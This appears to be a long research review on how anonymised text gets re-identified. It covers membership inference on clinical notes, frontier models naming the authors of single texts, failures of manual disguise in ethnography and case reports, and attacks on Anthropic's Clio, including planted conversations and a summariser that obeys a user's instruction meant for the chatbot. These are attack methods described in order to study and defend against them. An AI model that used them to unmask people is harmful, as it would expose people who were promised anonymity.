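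In *De-identification is not always enough* (2024), Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues trained a classifier to assign diagnosis codes to 8,066 de-identified discharge summaries from MIMIC. They then tested an attack that tries to identify which summaries were in the training data, using the fact that classifiers tend to respond differently to texts they have trained on. Given one summary from the training data and one from outside it, the attack would rank the one from the training data higher 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on half as many notes and cutting each to 1,500 tokens (words or parts of words) weakened the attack only moderately and made the classifier less accurate.

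De-identification does not prevent membership inference here, because the attacker has a copy of the person's note and can remove the names from it in the same way. An earlier study by Vakili and Dalianis also found that such attacks work about equally well on original and pseudonymised text. They concluded that membership inference is a poor way to measure the benefit of pseudonymising. Sarkar and colleagues instead conclude that pseudonymising gives no protection against it. Both conclusions are reasonable, because replacing names protects against readers who don't know the patient but not against someone who already has the patient's note.

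As with the attacks on online accounts, precision falls sharply when few of the people checked are in the data, so the attack is better for confirming a suspicion than for searching through many people. In the main test, the attack flagged training notes at a rate 47 percentage points higher than other notes. If it flagged 70% of people in the data and 23% of everyone else, for example, a flag would raise a 50% chance that someone is in the data to 75%, but a 1% chance to only about 3%.

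Sarkar and colleagues extracted key phrases from each real note and had GPT-3.5 write a synthetic note around them. A classifier trained on the synthetic notes did almost as well as one trained on real notes. But synthetic notes that useful had privacy risks similar to those of the real notes, as measured by membership inference. This is unsurprising, because each synthetic note was in effect a rewrite of one patient's record. In the EDPB's John Smith test, removing Smith's record from the source would also remove the note based on it.

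The result does not extend to generators that learn from many records under differential privacy. But the notes these generators produce would probably leave out the unusual cases, which are often what medical researchers most want to study.

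## Authorship experiments: what writing style gives away

The style of a model's summary is mostly the model's own, so it can expose the subject only if the text contains some of the subject's own writing or speech. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 could name the company behind 98% of texts generated by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Knowing which company's model wrote a summary does not help an attacker identify its subject.

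The subject's writing style survives in quotations, in first-person transcripts such as those Anthropic released, and in texts that a model has only lightly corrected. It can also appear in text the subject never wrote, if a model imitates their voice in a synthetic interview or short story. The nurse's remark about the gulls is too short to show much of her style.

### How stylometry works

Stylometry measures habits that writers seldom think about, such as how often they use small words like "of" and "upon", which punctuation they prefer, how long their sentences are and which short sequences of letters recur. Small words are especially useful because everyone uses them, whatever the topic. In the 1960s the statisticians Mosteller and Wallace used them to determine who wrote the disputed Federalist Papers.

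A common measure, Burrows' Delta, shows how the comparison works. For each of n common words, the analyst calculates how far a writer's rate of use lies from the average of all the writers, in standard deviations (z). The distance between writers A and B is the average difference:

Δ(A, B) = (1/n) × Σ |zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)|

An attacker calculates this distance between the anonymous text and each candidate's known writing, then picks the closest candidate. Newer systems replace the word counts with a neural network that learns which patterns distinguish writers. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, tested whether one such network, LUAR, relies on style. When they shuffled the words of each text, LUAR's accuracy fell from 71% to 20.5%. The accuracy of a general-purpose network that mostly represents meaning fell only from 38.5% to 36%.

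These methods need samples of each candidate's writing, which an employer has but a stranger may not. In Malik and Awan's test on Enron e-mails, LUAR picked the right sender out of 20 for 71% of messages, and a simpler program that counts words and letter sequences did so for 94%. Without signatures and quoted text, the figures fell to 58% and 85%. The nurse's employer could compare her interview transcript with her work e-mails in the same way, though this would probably work less well because people don't speak as they write. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer, 2026) cites evidence that an author's habits do not always carry over even from news articles to tweets.

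Older methods also needed a lot of anonymous text. Ma and colleagues cite a 2024 Reddit experiment in which an attack put the right author among its top eight candidates 2% of the time with one comment and 93% with 16.

### One text and no list of candidates

Desai and colleagues removed both requirements by giving language models a single text and asking who wrote it, without web search, writing samples or a list of candidates. Their attacker can therefore use only what a model learned in training. The authorship experiments cost about $2,700 in total, or a few cents per answer.

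The largest collection was 15,136 peer reviews by 3,342 people for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The conference never published the reviews or revealed who wrote them, so no model can have seen them in training. Hal Daumé III, a co-author of the study who had co-chaired the conference's programme, was the only member of the team with access to them. Six researchers also contributed 398 of their own unpublished reviews. The other texts were signed journal reviews, preprints about language processing, short stories and novel excerpts, and Reddit comments of at least 200 words. These were public, but all were published after Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September 2026. The researchers removed bylines and other direct identifiers but left in citations of the writer's own work.

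The table gives the percentage of texts for which each model named the right author. For preprints, any co-author counted.

| Texts | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews (15,136) | 55.5 | 48.8 | not run | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
| Contributed reviews (398) | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.3 | 40.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
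| Preprints (120) | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.9 | 31.7 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Stories (206) | 32.0 | 19.9 | 19.7 | 18.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
| Reddit comments (1,258) | 31.1 | 16.8 | 12.0 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Journal reviews (1,559) | 21.4 | 15.2 | 18.8 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 5.7 |

The ICML scoring accepts abbreviated first names and missing middle names; with exact matching, Fable 5.2 scored 50.2%. The score for journal reviews is low partly because of AI-written text. Pangram, a commercial detector, labelled about half of the reviews as AI-generated, and without those Fable 5.2 named 39% of the reviewers. DeepSeek's model, the only one with open weights, did far worse than the others in nearly every category. Attackers would therefore currently do best with a commercial model, whose developer could make it refuse. But Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused fewer than 2% of the texts in the main experiments. In another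 set-up, Fable 5.2 declined about a quarter of the Reddit comments, which suggests that developers could make refusals much more common.

An attacker also needs to know which answers to trust. The models gave a confidence level with each name. On the public texts, Fable 5.2 gave 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were correct. Only 0.3% of all its answers were wrong names given with at least 80% confidence. DeepSeek's model gave 25% or more for 72% of its answers, but only 7% of those were correct.

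As with the attacks on online accounts, precision would probably be lower on a set of interviews in which few speakers had published anything.

An attacker who knew who might have written the text would achieve higher precision and recall. When Desai and colleagues added the 3,672 names on ICML's public list of reviewers, Fable 5.2's accuracy on 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. Some reviewers had opted out of the list, so the highest possible score was 84%. A research group that publicly thanks its interviewees by name or discloses their employer gives attackers a similar list.

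Longer texts were easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 named the writers of 14% of the stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, though each group had only about 30 stories. Much shorter texts may be enough for a well-known writer. According to *Claude Opus can now identify an author from their writing*, the journalist Kelsey Piper gave Claude Opus 4.7 125 words of an unpublished essay, and it listed her as the most likely author. This is one anecdote about someone who has published a lot.

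### Whom the models recognise

Accuracy depended heavily on how much of a person's writing was likely to have been in the training data. The most widely reported Reddit figure, 69%, is for 165 comments by people who had posted or commented more than 500 times in the same forum over a year. Fable 5.2 named 13% of those with 1 to 50 contributions and 2% of those with none. It named the writers of 4% of stories by people without a profile on Goodreads, a book-review site, and of all stories by people whose books had more than 10,000 ratings there.

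Among the ICML reviewers, exposure in text predicted recognition better than academic standing did. Desai and colleagues counted how often each reviewer's name appeared near the name of a machine-learning conference in a large open collection of web text. This count had a correlation of 0.31 with how often Fable 5.2 recognised the reviewer, compared with 0.13 for number of papers and 0.11 for citations. None of these is a strong predictor, and a model's own rating of its familiarity with a name worked better.

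More reasoning helped most with people who were slightly familiar to a model. On Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated a little familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest, although there were only 19 such accounts. On very familiar accounts, accuracy stayed close to 90% at every setting. On unfamiliar accounts, it was zero until the highest setting, where it reached 8%. People with a modest amount of writing online therefore have the most to lose as models improve, because prolific writers are already easy to recognise. They cannot protect themselves from existing models by deleting old posts, because deletion does not change what those models have learned.

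For Reddit posts, the models had to give the author's username, not their real name. If someone posts about an illness from a new account, a correct answer would link the post to the person's main account, but an attacker would still have to find out who owns that account. Agents like those of Lermen and colleagues can sometimes identify the owner from facts in the account's posts.

Models can also imitate writers they recognise. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a username and a forum, had it write two comments in that person's style, and then asked it who had written them. For 166 accounts that it rated as familiar and had identified from real comments, it named the imitated person from at least one imitation 45% of the time. For 149 accounts that it neither rated as familiar nor had identified, it named none. A model that writes an anecdote in a prolific blogger's voice could therefore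 reveal who the anecdote is about, even if it changes every fact. But Opus 5.5 was judging its own imitations, and other models or human readers may not recognise them.

### Style or content

A model that correctly names a reviewer may not have recognised their writing style, because a review also reveals the reviewer's field, opinions and favourite literature. Desai and colleagues ran several tests to find out how much these clues contributed.

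In one experiment, Opus 5.5 saw only the title and abstract of a paper and had to name its reviewer. It was right for 2% of the journal reviews, but for 28% when it read the review. For 34 recent preprints that Pangram judged to be human-written, five keywords were enough to name an author of 12%, the title and abstract of 53%, and the full text of 76%. Knowing the topic therefore helps very little in identifying a reviewer but helps a lot in identifying a paper's authors, probably because the abstract describes their own research.

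These tests separate topic from everything else in the text, which in a full review includes arguments, complaints and recommended reading as well as style. Citations were the clearest non-stylistic clue. Only 106 of the 1,559 journal reviews cited the reviewer's own work, and Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 80% of those, compared with 17% of the others.

The models' explanations cited both content and style. For one review in a Nature journal, Fable 5.2 cited the reviewer's self-description as mainly a wellbeing researcher, their position in a specialist debate about income and happiness, and their British spelling and slightly non-native syntax. Across 5,000 ICML reviews, it was right more often when its explanation cited technical reasoning or earlier research, and wrong more often when it discussed the review's layout. This suggests that content mattered a great deal, but a model's account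 of how it reached an answer may not be accurate.

Rewriting is a better test because it changes the wording and is supposed to preserve the content. Any accuracy that remains after a good paraphrase must come mostly from the content.

### What survives when a model rewrites the text

Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite the texts twice to make the author's style harder to identify, and averaged the two results. Malik and Awan had a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, rewrite texts to sound clearer and more professional, a common everyday use of AI. In *I Am No One*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) had a small Llama model paraphrase blog posts and Google reviews. In the last two studies the attacker chose from a fixed list of writers. Khan and colleagues report F1, which combines precision and recall, and the other figures are percentages of texts correctly attributed.

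| Experiment | Texts | Possible writers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desai and colleagues, Opus 5.5 | Contributed reviews | No list | 41.2 | 15.6 |
| | Journal reviews | No list | 20.8 | 14.8 |
| | Reddit comments | No list | 16.8 | 10.4 |
| | Preprints | No list | 34.7 | 31.4 |
| Malik and Awan, LUAR | Blogs | 50 | 81.5 | 15.0 |
| | E-mails | 20 | 71.3 | 18.8 |
| | News articles | 25 | 71.0 | 70.0 |
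| Khan and colleagues, trained classifier | Blogs | 10 | 66.5 | 36.6 |
| | Google reviews | 9 | 76.8 | 29.4 |

Paraphrasing hid bloggers and e-mail writers much better than journalists and researchers. Each journalist in the news collection covers a fixed subject, so the subject of an article still indicates who wrote it. The preprints keep their methods, findings and technical vocabulary. Well-known fiction writers were also hard to hide. Opus 5.5 rated itself very familiar with the writers of 34 stories, and it named the writers of 32 of those stories before paraphrasing and an average of 27.5 afterwards. Plot and theme presumably identified them, since paraphrasing changed the prose.

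The large drop for the contributed reviews suggests that their wording mattered a lot, but only six people wrote them. Desai and colleagues also did not test Fable 5.2, their strongest attacker, on the rewritten texts, so the remaining risk is probably higher than the table shows.

In the journal reviews, which reflect ordinary use, Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 45% of the reviews that Pangram judged human-written, 24% of those it judged mixed and 3.5% of those it judged AI-generated. But a reviewer who has a model write the whole review may also leave the criticisms to the model, so the text may contain neither the reviewer's style nor their arguments. An interview transcript rewritten by a model would still contain the speaker's experiences and opinions.

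Light editing protects writers much less. On the blogs, a conventional grammar checker lowered LUAR's accuracy by 15 points, compared with 66.5 for heavy rewriting. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) also reports that AI-edited text differs only slightly from its human source on stylistic measures, and that these measures distinguish it from AI-generated text much better than from human writing. A research team that only has a model correct the grammar in its transcripts should assume that most of each speaker's style remains. Asking a model to make more extensive changes but preserve the author's voice still removed most of what LUAR relied on, though it left more of the word and letter patterns that simpler programs use.

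Khan and colleagues had the Llama model describe each writer's sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation from five samples, then rewrite the texts to suppress those habits. The attacker's F1 fell to 26 on the blogs and 21 on the Google reviews, well below the scores for plain paraphrase. Telling the model to write neutrally, without giving it a description of the writer, worked about as well (24 and 23).

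Some of this protection came from changing the content. For example, an article "on human stupidity" became a piece about "human behavior patterns". Khan and colleagues acknowledge that a lower attacker score could mean either hidden style or lost content. The effect is much stronger under differential privacy. With an epsilon of 25, the attacker's F1 on the blogs fell to 7, but the text became close to unreadable. With an epsilon of 100, the text was more readable, but the F1 was 58, much higher than after a plain paraphrase.

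Most of these tests use an attacker trained only on original texts, not rewritten ones. When Khan and colleagues retrained the attacker on rewritten Google reviews, its F1 rose from 21 to 35, still less than half of its score on the originals. Anyone who knows which tool an organisation uses could run public texts through it and train an attacker on the results.

Attackers can also combine several rewritten texts by the same person. With eight original blog posts by each of 20 writers, Malik and Awan's attacker identified everyone. With rewritten posts, its accuracy levelled off at about 50%. That is still poor protection for someone who was promised anonymity, since random guessing would be right only 5% of the time, but Malik and Awan present it as evidence that more text does not restore a writer's identity. Ma and colleagues argue that most tools miss this problem because they rewrite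 each text separately. Their method generates several versions of each text and chooses the combination that makes two batches by the same person look less alike and more like other people's writing. They report that this makes accounts harder to link as the batches grow, up to 16 texts each.

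## Human practice: how disguised people have been recognised

People often ask a language model to retell a true story with the details changed. Researchers, doctors and novelists have long done the same by hand, and readers have often recognised the subjects anyway. These cases show which changes fail to hide a person and which readers are able to recognise them. They are less useful for estimating how often disguise fails, because few people write about disguises that worked.

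### Degrees of disguise

The computer scientist Amy Bruckman, in *Studying the Amateur Artist* (2002), set out four levels of disguise for research on online communities.

| Level | What the researcher changes | Who could recognise the subject |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing; names or pseudonyms appear with permission | Anyone |
| Light | Names and some details, such as places, but not the group's name or the exact quotations | Members of the group, and outsiders after a little investigation |
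| Moderate | A mixture of light and heavy disguise | Depends on the mixture |
| Heavy | All names, other identifying details and any quotation a search could find; the researcher may add false facts | Probably only the subject |

Under light disguise, the researcher should leave out anything that could harm the subject. Heavy disguise allows harmful details because the subject is supposed to be unrecognisable, so a heavy disguise that fails can do the most damage. In *Ethical Guidelines for Research Online* (April 2002), Bruckman called heavy disguise "complete disguise" and wrote that nobody else would recognise the subject. The article says only that recognition is unlikely.

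False details used to disguise someone have to preserve the point of the story. Bruckman worked for the psychologist Sherry Turkle, who sometimes replaced a hardship in a subject's life with another that would probably have had a similar psychological effect. In Bruckman's invented example, a flash flood becomes an earthquake, but the subject still fears for his life and loses everything he owns. A model asked to change the details but keep the meaning would probably make the same kind of swap. A friend who knows about the flood could still recognise the subject from the rest of the story.

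Bruckman saw members of LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world, undo a fairly thorough disguise. In a 1998 book about LambdaMOO, the journalist Julian Dibbell replaced members' pseudonyms with invented ones, and for some members he also rewrote their characters' descriptions or changed their real home town, age or job. Members then worked together on a chart of who was who and passed it around. They generally understood that the disguise was meant to protect them, but found the detective work too much fun to resist. Outsiders without the chart still couldn't easily tell who was who, and a few years later the chart was hard to find.

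Bruckman could not hide the name of the group she studied, because she had built its site, an online world for children. One prominent member was home-schooled, and any description of her would have been easy to recognise. Bruckman therefore left out the family's reasons for home schooling, although they would have helped explain the girl's experiences.

### Searching for reworded quotations

Rewording a quotation is supposed to stop readers from finding the original with a search engine. Reagle (2022), in *Disguising Reddit sources and the efficacy of ethical research*, tested this on 22 published studies that quoted Reddit posts. Three quoted the posts word for word, and researchers said they had reworded them in the other 19. Reagle assumed an attacker with only the published study and free search tools. He searched for phrases of more than ten words on Google, on Reddit and on a site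 that searches Pushshift, an outside archive of Reddit, and usually checked no more than the first 20 results.

Reagle found original posts for all three studies that quoted verbatim and for 11 of the 19 that reworded their quotations. The searches found 38 of 41 verbatim passages and about 53 of 135 reworded ones (39%).

Many of the failures were simple mistakes. One study had added a single adjective to a 20-word phrase, and another had made only slight changes to punctuation. Several studies contained verbatim quotations although their authors said they did not. In one case, several co-authors had swapped quotations in and out during revisions, and one of them told Reagle, "We probably thought one person on the research team did the paraphrasing." None of the three search tools could find posts from another researcher's rewording, but the study gave the exact titles of the discussion threads,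 which led Reagle to all five posts. The writers of some posts Reagle found had since deleted them from Reddit.

Of the eight studies whose sources Reagle could not find, five drew on a dozen or more forums, ten years of posts, or forums they did not name. A larger pool of posts protects a quotation much as a larger anonymity set protects a person.

Three of the researchers Reagle interviewed had searched for their own disguised quotations before publishing. Reagle found none of the sources in two of those studies, but 12 of 17 in the third. The third study's researcher had searched Google for each quotation plus the word "reddit", whereas Reagle limited Google to Reddit's own pages and used the year given in the study. A better search may therefore find sources that a researcher's own check missed.

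In *Spinning words as disguise* (2022), Reagle and Gaur tested whether software could disguise quotations by rewording them. They ran ten quotations from Reddit posts labelled as fictional through two commercial tools that spammers use to disguise copied articles. Google found the original for 3 of the 20 results. Eighteen people, many of them researchers, also reworded three of the quotations by hand, and Google found the original for 7 of their 54 attempts. The two rates are similar, and the samples are too small to show whether people or software are better at this.

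Four of those seven rewordings came from one quotation that contained the words "toxic", "narcissist" and "gaslight". Replacing "toxic" with "radioactive" was enough to hide the source, but it changed the meaning somewhat. One tool turned "She has her boundaries for a reason" into "She has her borders for a factor". One participant reduced a sentence about switching off an Xbox to "You've got to know when to say No". Nobody could trace that version, but it no longer reports what the writer said. When Reagle and Gaur searched without specifying the forum, six of the seven handmade rewordings no longer led to the original on the first page of results. Naming the forum in a study therefore helps an attacker a great deal.

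These tests covered tracing a quotation to a Reddit account, but not identifying the person behind the account. Reagle also relied on search engines that mostly match words. A search agent can look for posts that describe the same events, so a reworded quotation is probably easier to trace now than it was in these tests.

### A village that recognised itself

In 1974 the American anthropologist Nancy Scheper-Hughes moved to a village in County Kerry, Ireland, to study mental illness in rural life. In her book she called the village Ballybran and merged features of different residents into composite characters. A later edition of the book, *Saints, Scholars, and Schizophrenics* (Scheper-Hughes, 2001), gives the village's real name, An Clochán, and describes her return in 1981.

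She told the villagers that it would be pointless to look for themselves in the book. One replied that each of them had pored over every page until they found the "bits and pieces" of themselves, and complained, "You turned us into amputees with hooks for fingers". The same villager had found their own words attributed to other characters. The use of composite characters had therefore not stopped the villagers from recognising themselves or, apparently, one another.

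The recognition caused harm. One woman had given up a man her family disapproved of so that she could care for her widowed father and unmarried brothers, and her neighbours had thought this was right. After she recognised herself in the book, some of them began to pity her or to wonder whether she was too attached to her family. Scheper-Hughes writes that the villagers were angrier about having their pain exposed to one another than about being exposed to the outside world. When she visited again in 1999, she cut her stay short because of the hostility.

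Murphy and Jerolmack report in *Ethnographic masking in an era of data transparency* that a journalist also publicly identified the village. But the villagers could identify much more than a stranger could, because they knew whom Scheper-Hughes had talked to and had heard many of the stories. Her friends estimated that forty or fifty copies of the text were circulating in the parish, many bought discreetly in Cork or Dublin or sent by relatives in America.

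A reader who suspects that the subject is one of 500 people they know needs about nine bits of information to pick out the right one, while a stranger searching the whole US population needs about 28. Acquaintances also know things that have never appeared online, so an editor who searches the web cannot tell which details they would recognise.

An acquaintance needs some reason to think they know the subject, and knowing who the writer is often gives them one. The villagers knew where Scheper-Hughes had lived. If someone posts a model's disguised anecdote about "a colleague" under their own name, their co-workers will know which office it describes, even if the model has changed the city.

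### What disguise costs the account

Scheper-Hughes later concluded that anonymity of this kind "fools few and protects no one", except perhaps the anthropologist. The sociologists Colin Jerolmack and Alexandra Murphy quote her in arguing more broadly against masking, their term for hiding or distorting details that identify people and places. They made this argument in the journal article *The Ethical Dilemmas and Social Scientific Trade-offs of Masking in Ethnography* (2019).

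Disguising people can damage the research itself. In *Forgive and Remember*, a study of how a hospital trained its surgeons, Charles Bosk changed the sex of one trainee to protect her. Almost thirty years later he revealed that she had been the only woman in the group, and that her sex was central to how the hospital worked, which he had not noticed at the time. His readers could not have noticed it either, because he had removed the evidence. Choosing which details to change means deciding which ones don't matter. Bosk got this wrong even though he had done the fieldwork himself, and a model working from a short summary is in a worse position to choose.

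Jerolmack met the same problem when reading someone else's work for his study of how gas drilling had changed Williamsport, Pennsylvania. He found an ethnography of the area from just before the drilling began, but its author had masked so many details about local leaders, events and organisations that Jerolmack could not directly compare particular groups over time.

Jerolmack thinks researchers should name people and places by default and mask only as far as ethics requires. For his book about pigeon keepers, he let the participants choose, and only one asked for anonymity. Murphy prefers to decide case by case with the participants. She would often use pseudonyms without changing other details, so that an employer who searches for a participant's name years later does not find the study. Pseudonyms alone give little protection against a reader who starts from the study and looks for the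 person.

Other ethnographers doubt that the benefits of openness outweigh its drawbacks. *Ethnography in the open science and digital age* (Jerolmack, Murphy and Reyes, 2024) summarises several replies to demands that ethnographers share their data. In one, *A dataset without a code book* (2024), Khan, Hirsch and Zeltzer-Zubida argue that the college students whose sex lives they studied would have told them less if the researchers had planned to share the data. They also argue that removing enough detail to keep the students anonymous would have left nothing meaningful. Pugh and Mosseri argue that people who expect researchers to name them would feel pressure to make their stories and feelings seem more coherent than they are.

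The Irish case is strong evidence that masking does not hide people from their neighbours, but it does not show that masking is useless. Dibbell's disguise kept most outsiders from identifying people in LambdaMOO. Many subjects have more to fear from a stranger or a future employer than from their friends, although in An Clochán people had more to fear from each other than from outsiders.

### Patients and fictional characters

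Psychotherapists have the same problem when they publish case histories. In 1967 the psychoanalyst Hans Kleinschmidt published an article on creativity in which he disguised his patient, the novelist Philip Roth, as a Southern playwright. Kleinschmidt kept Roth's childhood story about buying a bathing suit, which Roth later used in his novel *Portnoy's Complaint*. The literary scholar Jeffrey Berman connected the article to the novel in *The Talking Cure* (1985). Kleinschmidt had changed Roth's profession, a detail many people share, but the anecdote identified Roth once he had published it himself.

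Medical journals have responded by asking for consent as well as disguise. *Case Reports and Confidentiality* (Wilkinson, Fahy and colleagues, 1995) quotes the rules that the British Journal of Psychiatry introduced in January 1994. The patient should consent and read the report before the author submits it, and the author may change personal details only if the report remains accurate. In the journal's *Consent form*, patients acknowledge that it cannot guarantee complete anonymity and that a relative, or someone who looked after them in hospital, may identify them. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many journals follow, requires consent if there is any doubt about anonymity. It also asks authors to confirm that the changes they made to disguise the patient do not distort the scientific meaning.

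Some doctors have resisted asking patients for permission. In a case put to the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a journal about sexual problems said it had usually relied on disguise instead, because asking might damage the relationship on which treatment depended. The journal recognised that this went against the advice of Britain's medical association and regulator. Someone who asks a model to disguise a story about a friend usually doesn't ask the friend's permission either, since the friend never sees the text.

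Libel law protects people against damaging false statements, even in texts that do not name them. A text counts as being about someone if reasonable readers who know that person would take it to be about them, even if the writer calls it fiction.

In *Bindrim v. Mitchell* (1979), a California appeal court applied this test to a novel. The novelist Gwen Davis Mitchell had attended nude group therapy run by the psychologist Paul Bindrim, after signing an agreement not to write about it. The therapist in her novel *Touching* ran similar sessions, but he was a psychiatrist with a different name and appearance. Several witnesses recognised Bindrim anyway, and the court largely upheld the verdict in his favour. It compared the novel with his tape recordings of the real sessions, and treated scenes where the fictional therapist behaved worse than Bindrim had as false statements about Bindrim. A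 dissenting judge objected that this made the novel libellous because it was fiction.

Under this ruling, changing the facts can make matters worse if readers still recognise the subject. For example, if a model disguises a colleague's divorce as a drinking problem, co-workers who recognise the colleague from the rest of the story may believe the drinking is real.

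## Deployed systems that publish summaries of people's conversations

Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have all published reports on how people use their chatbots, using models to read the conversations. Unlike a disguised anecdote, each report describes many people at once. The best-documented system is Clio, which Anthropic built to study conversations with Claude. In Clio, one model writes descriptions of the users, and another checks whether the descriptions could identify anyone.

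Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe Clio, a system that summarises groups of similar conversations. A model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wants, in a sentence or two. The model is instructed to leave out names, places, contact details and all other proper nouns. Clio then converts these descriptions into embeddings, groups similar ones into clusters, and drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. For each remaining cluster, a model reads a sample of the descriptions and writes a title and a two-sentence summary. Finally, a model rates each summary for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those rated below 3. Analysing 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

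A rating of 1 means the text could single out one person or a very small group, and a 2 means it points to a particular organisation or community. A 3 means it might narrow the possibilities to "a few thousand people". For example, a request for help inviting relatives to Springfield, Ohio, would do this. This scale is far stricter than the common rule that an anonymity set should contain at least five people. But an attacker who has narrowed the search to 4,000 people may need only three more details to single out one of them.

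The scale measures whether a text identifies someone, not how sensitive it is. The auditor's instructions, which Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz reproduce in a study discussed below, give a conversation about severe suicidal thoughts as an example that should score 5.

Anthropic relies on these safeguards only for research. When it uses Clio to look for abuse, it switches off the minimum cluster size and the auditor, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts.

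### Why describing a group reveals less

Every detail in a summary of one interview is true of the same person, so each one shrinks the anonymity set, whereas the details in a summary of a group may belong to different people. Suppose the Norwegian nurse asks a chatbot about Huntington's disease, and Clio puts her conversation in a cluster with 200 others about caring for ill relatives. Even if the summary mentioned Huntington's disease, veterinary work and northern Norway, a reader could not tell whether any one user fits all three.

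Clio also prompts the model to describe what the conversations have in common, so a detail that only one person mentioned, such as a cannery fire, should be left out. If at least 50 members share every detail in the summary, at least 50 people fit it.

However, the minimum size applies to the cluster, not to each detail in its summary. If a summary of 200 people's conversations mentions the cannery fire, that detail describes one person. Clio has no rule that prevents this, so the protection depends on the models leaving out details that only one user mentioned.

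### Anthropic's own evaluation

Tamkin and colleagues ran the auditor on data from 5,000 Claude conversations at three stages. It gave about 10% of the raw conversations a score of 1 or 2. After a model condensed each conversation into a short description, that share fell to about 1.5%. The auditor gave almost all of the cluster summaries a 5 and the rest a 4.

They also tested the auditor on 1,237 cluster summaries. They left 607 as Clio had written them and inserted fictional private information, such as names, addresses and financial details, into the others. The auditor classified 98% correctly.

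This test shows that the auditor notices private details that someone has added to a harmless text. It is weaker evidence that the auditor notices combinations of ordinary details, which caused most of the successful attacks on interviews and online accounts. Tamkin and colleagues also used the auditor, which is part of Clio, to measure Clio, so their results miss any kind of leak it overlooks. The auditor's 2% error rate is about as large as the 1.5% it reported for the short descriptions, although the researchers made the test harder than ordinary text.

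### Details from one person in a group summary

Mehta (2026), in *CanaryBench*, tested a summariser that does not leave out individual details. Mehta generated 3,000 conversations, planted traceable strings such as invented email addresses in most of them, and clustered the conversations by topic. The summariser simply quoted examples from each cluster. Its summaries exposed a planted string in 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings appeared, because each summary quotes only a few conversations.

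Mehta then published only clusters with at least 25 conversations and ran software that removes email addresses, phone numbers and similar patterns. No planted strings appeared, but the number of published clusters fell by 41%, from 54 to 32. Mehta did not test the two measures separately, but the redaction probably prevented most of the leaks, because a summary of 25 conversations can quote an email address as easily as a summary of five. The software also had patterns that matched the planted strings, and no set of patterns could cover every identifying detail, such as a cannery fire. CanaryBench does not test Clio, which describes conversations instead of quoting them.

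A model instructed to leave names out has to recognise them first. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, collected more than 12,000 real but uncommon names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. They put the names into two-sentence texts and asked 12 models to find them. Most of the models recognised nearly all of a set of popular American first names, but they typically missed 20% to 40% of the uncommon ones. Two newer Gemini models, which the team tested after the paper was accepted, found 92% to 93% of them. Human volunteers correctly classified only about two-thirds of a sample of the uncommon names.

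Pham and colleagues also gave Claude models Clio's published instructions for describing a single conversation, and tested them on simulated conversations in which a user asks for help rewording a short text that mentions someone. The description included an uncommon name in 3.9% of cases. When the user also asked the chatbot to keep the name as written, the rate rose to 18.2%, because the summarising model sometimes followed an instruction meant for the chatbot. For popular names the rate was 7.6% either way, mostly because of names like Austin and Virginia, which are also places.

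The auditor gave the descriptions that leaked uncommon names an average rating of 2.3, which is low enough for removal. But it rated about 10% of them no lower than the description of the same conversation without the added request, compared with 0.6% for popular names. An analyst would see a name only if it also got into the summary of a whole cluster, a step Pham and colleagues did not test. But they point out that the instructions for writing cluster summaries do not tell the model to omit private information, although Tamkin and colleagues write that the instructions do.

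Newer models have probably reduced this problem. But nearly all of Clio's estimated cost comes from reading every conversation, and Anthropic originally used a small, cheap model, Claude 3 Haiku, for that step. Companies that analyse millions of conversations have a reason to keep using cheap models, so results for the best models may not apply to them.

### Planted conversations

These tests assume an attacker who only reads the published summaries. In *CLIOPATRA* (2026), Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz tested Clio against an attacker who also adds conversations to the pool it analyses. They published the study in March and revised it in October.

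They ran Clio on their own hardware from its published instructions, and did not attack Anthropic's system or any real user. They mixed invented medical conversations about 100 targets into a sample of real ones from a public dataset. The attacker knows a target's age, sex and one or more symptoms, and wants to learn an illness from the target's medical history. The aim is to learn something new about a person the attacker already knows, as a colleague or relative might, rather than to identify someone. The attacker can decline to answer if the summaries reveal nothing useful.

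| Models running Clio | Conversations analysed | Symptoms the attacker knows | Targets for whom the attacker named an illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1,000 | 1 | 65% |
| Claude | 1,000 | 1 | 17% |
| Claude | 1,000 | 5 | 26% |
| Claude | 10,000 | 5 | 8% |
| Claude | 100,000 | 5 | 2% |

With the Qwen models, 98.4% of the named illnesses were right. With the Claude models, 100% were right at both 1,000 and 100,000 conversations. A strong model that saw no summaries and guessed from the age, sex and one symptom was right for 22% of the targets.

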